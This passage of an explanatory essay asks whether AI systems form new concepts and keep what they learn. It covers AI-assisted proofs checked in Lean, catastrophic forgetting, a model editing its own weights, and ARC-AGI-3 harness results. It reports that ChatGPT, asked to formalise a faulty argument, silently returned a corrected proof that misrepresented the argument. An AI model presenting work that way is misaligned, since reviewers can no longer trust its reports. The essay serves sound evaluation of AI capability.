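F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

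where G is a constant. Halving the distance makes the force four times as strong. The same law covers tides and falling apples, which is why gravity is a more powerful concept than a good table of orbits.

To see whether the network had organised its knowledge around this law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict forces. A network that already represented something like gravity should have found this easy, but this one predicted the wrong forces. A program that searched for a formula to fit its predictions found a different, meaningless one for each sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned many local regularities that were good enough to predict orbits.

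The study shows that accurate prediction is poor evidence that a network has formed such concepts. It leaves open whether networks can form them, because nothing in the network's training rewarded finding a law that also worked elsewhere.

### A model that has never read about relativity

Hassabis's proposed test, in which a model trained on science from before 1901 has to derive Einstein's results of 1905, would remove the possibility that the model had read the answer. It would still be difficult to mark. In 1895 the physicist Hendrik Lorentz had already used a "local time" for moving bodies,

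t′ = t − vx/c²,

where v is the body's speed, x its position and c the speed of light. He treated it as a mathematical aid. Einstein's new idea was that clocks on the moving body really show a different time, and that people in relative motion disagree about which events happen at once. A model could therefore write down a formula close to Einstein's without having his concept. Better evidence would be a prediction that follows from the concept, for example that a clock moving at 60% of the speed of light advances four hours while five pass for someone at rest.

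The training text would also need careful screening, because a later preface or a misdated scan could give the idea away.

### Points one unit apart

Open problems in mathematics offer a partial substitute, because their solutions are supposed to be unpublished. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in January GPT-5.2 Pro solved several problems left by Paul Erdős, but that some already had solutions in the literature. One had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

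The result of 20 May was different. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, nearly every point has four neighbours at that distance, so there are about 2n pairs. It is better to shrink the grid until points that were √65 apart are one unit apart. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point away from the edges now has 16 such neighbours, and there are about 8n pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways do better still, but the gain is slow. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could beat

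n^(1 + o(1)),

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large arrangements with more than n^(1 + δ) pairs. The model constructed them using number fields, which are number systems that extend the fractions, and an established argument named after Golod and Shafarevich. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote an explanation of it. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, called the result a milestone in AI mathematics, and that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto described it as the first autonomously produced AI result he found exciting in itself.

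The disproof was probably not luck. Liu writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found a slightly weaker one within days, and Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports a study in which GPT-5.5 Pro reproduced the result by itself in eight attempts.

Mathematicians praised the method for its novelty. Number fields and the Golod–Shafarevich argument were both decades old, but their use on this problem was new. In Boden's terms, the model combined familiar ideas in a way that was new to everyone. This is a considerable achievement, though a lesser one than inventing number fields.

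### What a Lean check establishes

Many of the later results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. Mathlib, the library that Gangloff studied, is also written in Lean. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks proofs, starting from a few axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. A user who lacks a proof can write "sorry" in its place, so checking a result also requires making sure that none of these gaps remain.

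The mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggested four questions to ask about any Lean proof made by AI, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Programs can answer the last three questions, but someone has to read the statement and its definitions to answer the first. Suppose someone proves that all points of a certain kind lie on a line, but has defined the kind so that no such points exist. The theorem is true and easy to prove, but it proves nothing about the points that anyone cares about.

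A written proof can be wrong even when the Lean code that comes with it passes Lean's check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked ChatGPT to translate a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted it even though the argument ChatGPT had been asked to translate was wrong.

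This matters for finding new concepts because the ideas in the paper may not be the ones in the proof that the computer checked.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a smooth flow can stop being smooth by developing a singularity in finite time. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said its system had coordinated up to 10,000 agents for 88 hours.

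The proof lets an outside force act on the fluid. Clay's official description of the problem allows this, but mathematicians would learn more from a breakdown without force, and Liu stresses that OpenAI did not prove that version. A Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines accompanies the paper. Bastounis and two colleagues found that the certificate and the written proof differ in places. In one estimate, the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function and the Lean code uses five, because they reach their bounds by different arguments. The researchers conclude that the certificate cannot show that the written proof is right, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong.

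The origin of the ideas is also disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying related equations. They had built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of the method he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI denied the allegations, according to Scientific American. If Buckmaster is right, a central idea may have come from people. Checking the proof in Lean cannot settle this, because a proof does not record where its ideas came from.

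Several other results from the year are impressive but provide little evidence about whether AI forms new concepts. The table lists their status as Liu described it in November.

| Result | Who produced it | Check | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about reversing maps made of polynomials (July) | Alpöge with Claude Fable 5 | Isabelle, another proof checker | Verified; the two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, remains open |
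| Ten open problems in mathematics and computer science (August) | OpenAI's Astra | Lean, for all ten | Researchers suggested that key ideas came from their unpublished work |
| A complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, a question from 1947 (August) | Alpöge with an internal version of Claude | Lean | Experts find it plausible and are still examining it |
| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force (November) | Buckmaster and Alpöge with much help from AI | Lean | No independent check yet; the numerical part is unpublished |

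### Hundreds of results at once

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. According to Liu, they belong to 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 attempted problems. Understanding AI reports 706 results and *Quanta Magazine* 377, apparently because some reports count papers and others count something closer to families. The model usually worked from a single prompt and used about three hours of computing per solution (thezvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*).

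About half of the manuscripts were unverified when they came out. Within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. OSVerify, a proof-checking agent that Liu describes, found mistakes in each of eleven manuscripts it examined, although not every mistake invalidates a proof. In mid-November many of the results with Lean code had still not gone through Buzzard's last two checks.

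Other mathematicians have nevertheless begun to use the results. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several cases. Murphy used a theorem about the zeta function (described below) to prove facts about class numbers, a topic in algebra. Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam independently extended a bound on matrix multiplication from the complex numbers to every other field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). So far mathematicians have mostly reused the theorems, which they can do without adopting any concept from the proofs.

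### A limit for multiplying matrices

The bound that Navot and Zuiddam extended concerns how fast the work of multiplying two n by n matrices must grow with n. The method taught in school needs about n³ multiplications, and Strassen's needs about n^2.81. By 2024 the best known power was about 2.371, and many researchers thought it could come arbitrarily close to 2. The power claimed in one of the October manuscripts was 9/4, or 2.25.

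On 24 November OpenAI claimed that 9/4 is also the limit. The new manuscript states that any method needs at least

n^(9/4) / 2

multiplications or divisions, even if additions cost nothing. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the school method. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) outlines the argument, which works by contradiction. It turns to a task that seems to have nothing to do with matrices, checking that none of several separate lists contains a repeated item. A faster way of multiplying matrices would make it possible to compress the circuits for this task below a size that mathematicians have already proved necessary.

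Like the unit-distance proof, the matrix multiplication result links two subjects that looked separate. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици*, it also relies on a companion paper that gives a geometric account of Strassen's theory of such problems. That account could be a new concept if it also helps with other problems. The result is still provisional because the Lean proof covers only methods that never divide, which is less than the manuscript claims, and no outside expert had confirmed the rest when OpenAI published it.

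### The Riemann hypothesis

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

where s can be a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. The sum works only when the real part is above 1, but there is exactly one natural way to extend the function to other values. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

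These zeros determine how far the primes deviate from their average spacing. If the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is off by less than (√x ln x)/(8π) for all but small x. When x is ten billion, this allows an error of about 92,000 in a count of 455 million primes, and the actual error is 3,104. One of OpenAI's October results had shown only that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and mathematicians considered even that a huge advance.

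On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have changed the question without detection. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code proves Mathlib's statement.

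Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The code also proves a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. On 22 November the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

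ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Litt considers the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but says no human understands it yet.

### What was new in the Riemann proof

For now, the best evidence about the ideas is Alpöge's four-page note. Serious work began on 6 October, according to the summary in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He tried several approaches, made the decisive step on 15 November by combining established methods, and had the generalised version a day later. He writes that he set the direction and that Claude proposed important ideas for combining the methods. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics involved.

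IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the length of a chain of theta lifts used in the proof. Theta lifts are an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind. The suggested length was √X, where X is a quantity in the argument, so the chain gets longer as X grows. This detail alone is not enough to judge whether the suggestion was the new idea that makes the whole proof work or the sort of adjustment an expert makes after trying a few other lengths.

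The argument relies mostly on existing mathematics. According to Torres's summary, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Terence Tao found on a first look that it uses much of the Langlands program, a network of results and conjectures that connects number theory with the study of symmetry.

The length of the code is weak evidence of novelty. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that in August Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in some 14 million lines, but mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s. Much of the Riemann code may likewise be known theory that nobody had yet written in Lean.

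According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March, before any of these results, that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure" that a proof requires either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If so, the proof that now exists should contain something new. But a new connection is a combination, and Alpöge's account points to that more than to a new type of mathematics. Tao could also have been wrong, and the proof might need only patience and a command of more theory than any one person has.

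Tao's comments on the announcement explain why it is hard to say more. He ranked three results that appeared on 20 November by how well people understand them so far. A readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down ranked first. The Navier–Stokes proof without an outside force ranked second because it was readable but incomplete. The Riemann proof ranked last because it existed only in Lean. The unit-distance result would rank near the top, because nine mathematicians have rewritten it for others.

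If Claude did form a new concept, it should appear in the code as a definition or a repeated pattern of argument that is absent from earlier work and shortens many later steps. Finding one among 17 million lines will take time, though Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already written a draft explaining some of the methods. Gangloff's findings about Mathlib suggest that even after one is found, its value will be hard to judge until others have used it. The next step could follow the chess study by testing whether number theorists can learn an idea from the proof and then solve other problems they couldn't solve before. If they can, the idea is a concept, whether a person or a machine thought of it first.

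A proof by someone working alone, without AI, would have been a useful comparison. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis this way, and a colleague posted it on the same day as Alpöge's, but within about eight hours readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

### Who asks the questions

Most of this record is consistent with Hassabis's complaint that models solve problems but do not find the right questions. Erdős posed the unit-distance problem 80 years ago, and Riemann's hypothesis is twice as old. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge. In October OpenAI supplied the 4,000 problems and instructed the model to find a full solution even if a problem was open. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra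 Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi's commentary on the August results, says that often the only barrier to a result is that nobody has asked a model the right question.

However, the record is a biased sample. Companies demonstrate their models on famous problems because everyone can recognise a solution. Since people chose these problems, the results give little evidence of whether a model can choose good problems itself.

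The AI still has to choose some questions, because a long proof consists of smaller ones. When Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. Anthropic reports that a team of agents wrote, checked and proved all the intermediate statements. Those agents had a known proof to follow, but the Riemann project had none, so someone had to decide which intermediate results were worth attempting. Alpöge says that he and Claude shared that work, but not exactly how they divided it.

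The strongest evidence against the complaint is a result from August. While trying and failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a research version of Claude proved that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the line where the hypothesis places all of them. The previous record was a little over two fifths. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product of the original request. Human mathematicians work this way too. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Ryan Williams of MIT says that his failed attempts to resolve a conjecture about computation gave him the means to solve other problems.

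*Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof of the result by Lamzouri and a slightly better figure by Knausgård, both produced within about two months of it. Claude had therefore moved from a question it could not answer to one that specialists considered worth pursuing. But mathematicians had been measuring progress by the share of zeros on the line for decades, so Claude had recognised a good question that already existed. A clearer case of a new concept would be a definition or conjecture that no mathematician had thought of, that a model proposed without being asked, and that mathematicians then found worth working on.

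## Whether one system can keep what it learns and join the three abilities

The woman who works out how to open a lettered lock can open another one next month and build on the idea for years. A language model can build on its discoveries in this way only if something preserves them after its context ends.

### Ways of keeping a lesson

A system can store a lesson outside the network as a note or a program, as agents with skill libraries do. Storing is quick, people can read and correct the result, and a new note does not damage an old one. But the system has to find the right note when it needs it, and agents do much worse when they have to search a large collection. A note also holds only what the model put into words, and some skills are hard to write down, such as the feel for a binding ring that a person gets from opening a hundred locks.

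Developers can also collect records of what agents did, pick out the successes and use them to train the next version of the network. That version no longer needs the note, but the retraining may happen months after an agent learned the lesson, and the developers decide which lessons to include.

Finally, a system could change its weights while in use, as Sutton's OaK agent would. Researchers call this continual learning if the new learning lasts and the system keeps its earlier abilities. Neural networks are bad at it, for two separate reasons.

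### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A network that trains only on something new can abruptly lose much of what it had learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network stores what it has learned across shared weights, so a change that helps with one task can harm its performance on another. Researchers first saw this in small networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it still happens in large language models.

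A network with two weights is enough to show this. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

In an old problem, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. The network has solved it with weights of 1 and 1. In a new problem, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right answer is 3. If the network trains on the new problem alone, only the first weight changes, because the second input is 0. That weight rises to 3, and the network now outputs 4 for the old problem instead of 2.

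| How the network learns the new problem | Weights | Old problem (right answer 2) | New problem (right answer 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has not started | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It practises the new problem alone | 3, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| It practises both problems | 3, −1 | 2 | 3 |
| It practises the new one, with a penalty for changing weights | 2, 1 | 3 | 2 |

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the usual remedies into three groups. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, as in the third row. It works well if the developers still have the old examples and enough computing power to train on them again. Regularization limits how far important weights can move. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, slows changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In the last row both weights matter equally to the old problem, so the penalty stops w₁ halfway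 and the network gets both problems wrong. The third group adds capacity. A third weight of 2, used only for the new problem, would make both answers right, but the network then grows with each task and needs a signal identifying the current one.

Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th task, about what a simple linear model achieves. Replaying old examples does not address this, because the problem is learning new tasks. The group remedied it by continually resetting a few of the least useful units to random values.

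### Nested Learning and the laboratories' bets

People forget too, but more gradually. Transformer attributes this partly to a division of labour in the brain. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and with little overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly.

*Nested Learning* (2025), from Google Research, builds a similar difference in speed into an artificial network. Some parts update often to handle the immediate context, while others update rarely and hold more stable patterns. A single surprising lock would therefore change the fast parts and leave the slow ones almost unchanged. According to IBM, a prototype called Hope outperformed a standard language-model design at predicting text and answering common-sense questions. It also beat several competing models at finding details hidden in long texts.

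Google's paper says that Hope also improves continual learning. But results on predicting text and searching long documents are indirect evidence of that, and Gabe Goodhart of IBM says they do not resolve the problem of forgetting. He also sees a practical obstacle, which is that customers trust a model partly because its behavior stays consistent, and a model that kept learning might come to behave differently for each user.

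Some people at the laboratories expected faster progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* described a different bet, that updating the weights may be unnecessary. New employees often take six months or more to become productive. If a model's context could hold six months of work experience, and the model learned well enough from it, its weights would not need to change.

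A preprint from November 2026 describes something closer to a system that alters itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a workspace for running programs. They switched off the usual training tools, so the model had to work out which weights to change. It could test an edit on itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight sessions it submitted three edits. The best raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another raised it by 4 points, and the third made no clear difference.

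Downes (2026) suggests in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that people may one day cite the paper as a major turning point. That seems premature, because each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the three smaller models that the team tried either made no edit or broke themselves. In an earlier experiment at MIT, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a large gain from a tiny change suggests that the small model already had much of the ability but seldom used it.

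### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's test ARC-AGI-3 measures learning over a much shorter period, the length of one game. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and rely on ideas the designers expect everyone to have, for example that objects persist and can bump into each other.

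The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished when they first encountered them.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes as well as on how many levels it finishes. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

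(h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore gets 1%. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose people need 10 actions for each level. An AI matches them on the first two levels, takes 20 actions on each of the next two, and never finishes the last. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 32%,

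although it finished four levels out of five.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs, which is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence, but not how much computing it uses. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid human testers roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses.

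A score of 100% is also higher than an average person would get. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Some testers fail to finish, and squaring the ratio heavily penalizes those who make many unnecessary moves.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The best model scored 0.37% on the day ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players. The foundation later changed the baseline to a mid-ranked successful player, and under the revised rules Claude Opus 4.6 led the launch models with 0.50%. The table gives later scores on the standard set-up, including three from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

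| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at launch | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% |

Practice on similar games may explain part of the rise. The foundation had found signs of such practice in its older puzzles, which represent colours as numbers. Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness is the work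 of one person and this result is not direct evidence about Astra, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole rise to better learning.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness treats all companies' models alike and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises a long history so the model can continue from it. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

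OpenAI had described the problem in July while testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. It kept the past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so the model had to analyze the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both features raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth of the previous amount.

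The size of the effect is clearest when Astra spends different amounts of reasoning on each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Keeping information from earlier moves mattered more than reasoning harder about the next one. The bottom row is also hard to explain by preserved reasoning. If that setting leaves little private reasoning to preserve, much of the gap probably comes from a better record of the game. ARC Prize switched on both features together, so its figures cannot separate their effects.

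How we interpret the gap depends on what we count as a single machine. If a single machine means one trained network with nothing outside its context, neither score measures its ability exactly. The standard harness removes material that could have stayed in the context, so 62.7% understates what the network can do, while the adapter needs extra software to manage the summaries. Outsiders also cannot confirm that a company's service uses only one network, because it may use hidden tools. Entries to the foundation's public competition avoid this problem. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that they run for nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access, though these limits also rule out the largest models.

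If the machine includes its harness and notes, 99.9% is the fairer score, because the adapter stores Astra's work without supplying any method for playing. Chollet makes a similar distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that are open to every customer and rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. Results from a Duke University harness support this distinction. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another, so the people who wrote the harness deserve most of the credit for the first result. Strands Agents, which develops agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness. How much of that score to credit to the model depends on what the harness contains.

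The loosest meaning, a group of different models, hardly matters for these games because nobody had to attach a specialist for mazes or another for moving objects. But the test treats each game as a first encounter, so even the 99.9% doesn't show whether Astra would remember a lesson the following week.

### Profiles of breadth

A single test of games also leaves out most of what people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of research on human test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points.

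| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
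| Long-term memory storage | Learning lastingly from new experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick reading, sums and reactions | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

To earn points for storing memories, a system might have to recall the ending of a novel a user showed it the day before, or format a balance sheet by a rule discussed earlier that week. Neither model earned any points. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, since a user has to explain everything again in each session.

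They consider long contexts a workaround that hides the weakness. A long context takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They criticize looking things up in a database on similar grounds, and suggest instead a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. But if one system kept notes, another changed its weights, and both could remember and use the same things a month later, it would be hard to say why the one with notes had less breadth, so the objection to notes has to be that they work worse in practice.

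The total can also mislead, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit, because a system could score 90% and still store nothing. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) re-scores the same results so that strong abilities cannot make up for missing ones. GPT-5's four working-memory scores were 100%, 0%, 25% and 50%, which average 44%. Their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is only 1.9%, even with the zero counted as a tiny positive number.

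The profile covers the three abilities unevenly. It tests whether a system invents facts, which is part of knowing what it does not know, and GPT-5 scored zero on that. Newer models would probably do better, since several now give far fewer false answers. The profile also tests whether a system can find an unstated rule from examples. But no task requires a system to devise a method, keep it and use it on a later problem, so a machine could score 100% using only tools that people had given it.

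### Astra and the older tests

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) appeared on 10 September, a week after Brockman said that AGI had arrived. It begins by saying that no test of AGI is generally accepted, then compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. Its evidence includes ARC-AGI-3 and OpenAI's own figures, such as 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

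The comparison has no results from Astra for some of the older proposals. It can cite only earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must produce something its designers cannot explain from its design. AGI Society says Astra has never been evaluated directly on other proposed dimensions. Its list of proposals includes Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra could not attempt this without a body. The comparison also includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed. A machine would have to complete at least eight of them to give strong evidence of generality.

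OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the claims about Astra, but a different internal model had found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Adding the two records together would describe the company's abilities rather than those of any one system. Most of the evidence about the three abilities also comes from different systems, so it doesn't show that one system has all three. DreamCoder built libraries, Gemma 2 had signals for unfamiliar names, and AlphaZero had chess concepts that people lacked.

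### All three abilities in one system

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to requiring the three abilities together. A player has to recognise what it does not yet understand and choose moves that will reveal it, form an idea of how the objects behave, and turn that idea into a method for later levels. A player that does not notice its own ignorance wastes moves and loses points.

ARC Prize describes a maze game from the runs in which Astra could use its own code. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. When guards appeared, it added rules for fighting them, and later a model of how patrols move. The set also included the program that checked its predictions. Each new part built on earlier ones, and for harder games Astra assembled its own small libraries.

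This is good evidence that one system can join modest forms of all three abilities, at least for as long as a game lasts. It is weaker evidence about each ability separately, partly because the designers built the games from a small set of ideas that people share. Nobody asked Astra how confident it was, so the runs do not show whether it can judge its own knowledge when it gets no quick correction. Astra also made a new set of tools for each game, so the runs do not show a method from one game helping in another.

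ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as a person. It had expected that an AI might solve the games but need many more moves than people. Its staff are now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where no designer has set the goal.

An ordinary job already requires this, since a new employee has to find out what she does not know, learn the firm's concepts, devise ways of working and remember them the next month. Dwarkesh Podcast gives a reason to expect slower progress at such work than in games. Developers can run a thousand agents on identical copies of a programming task, but an online shop would soon block a thousand agents practising the same purchase. Nobody can replay six months in an office either, so a system would have to learn from a single attempt and keep what it learned.
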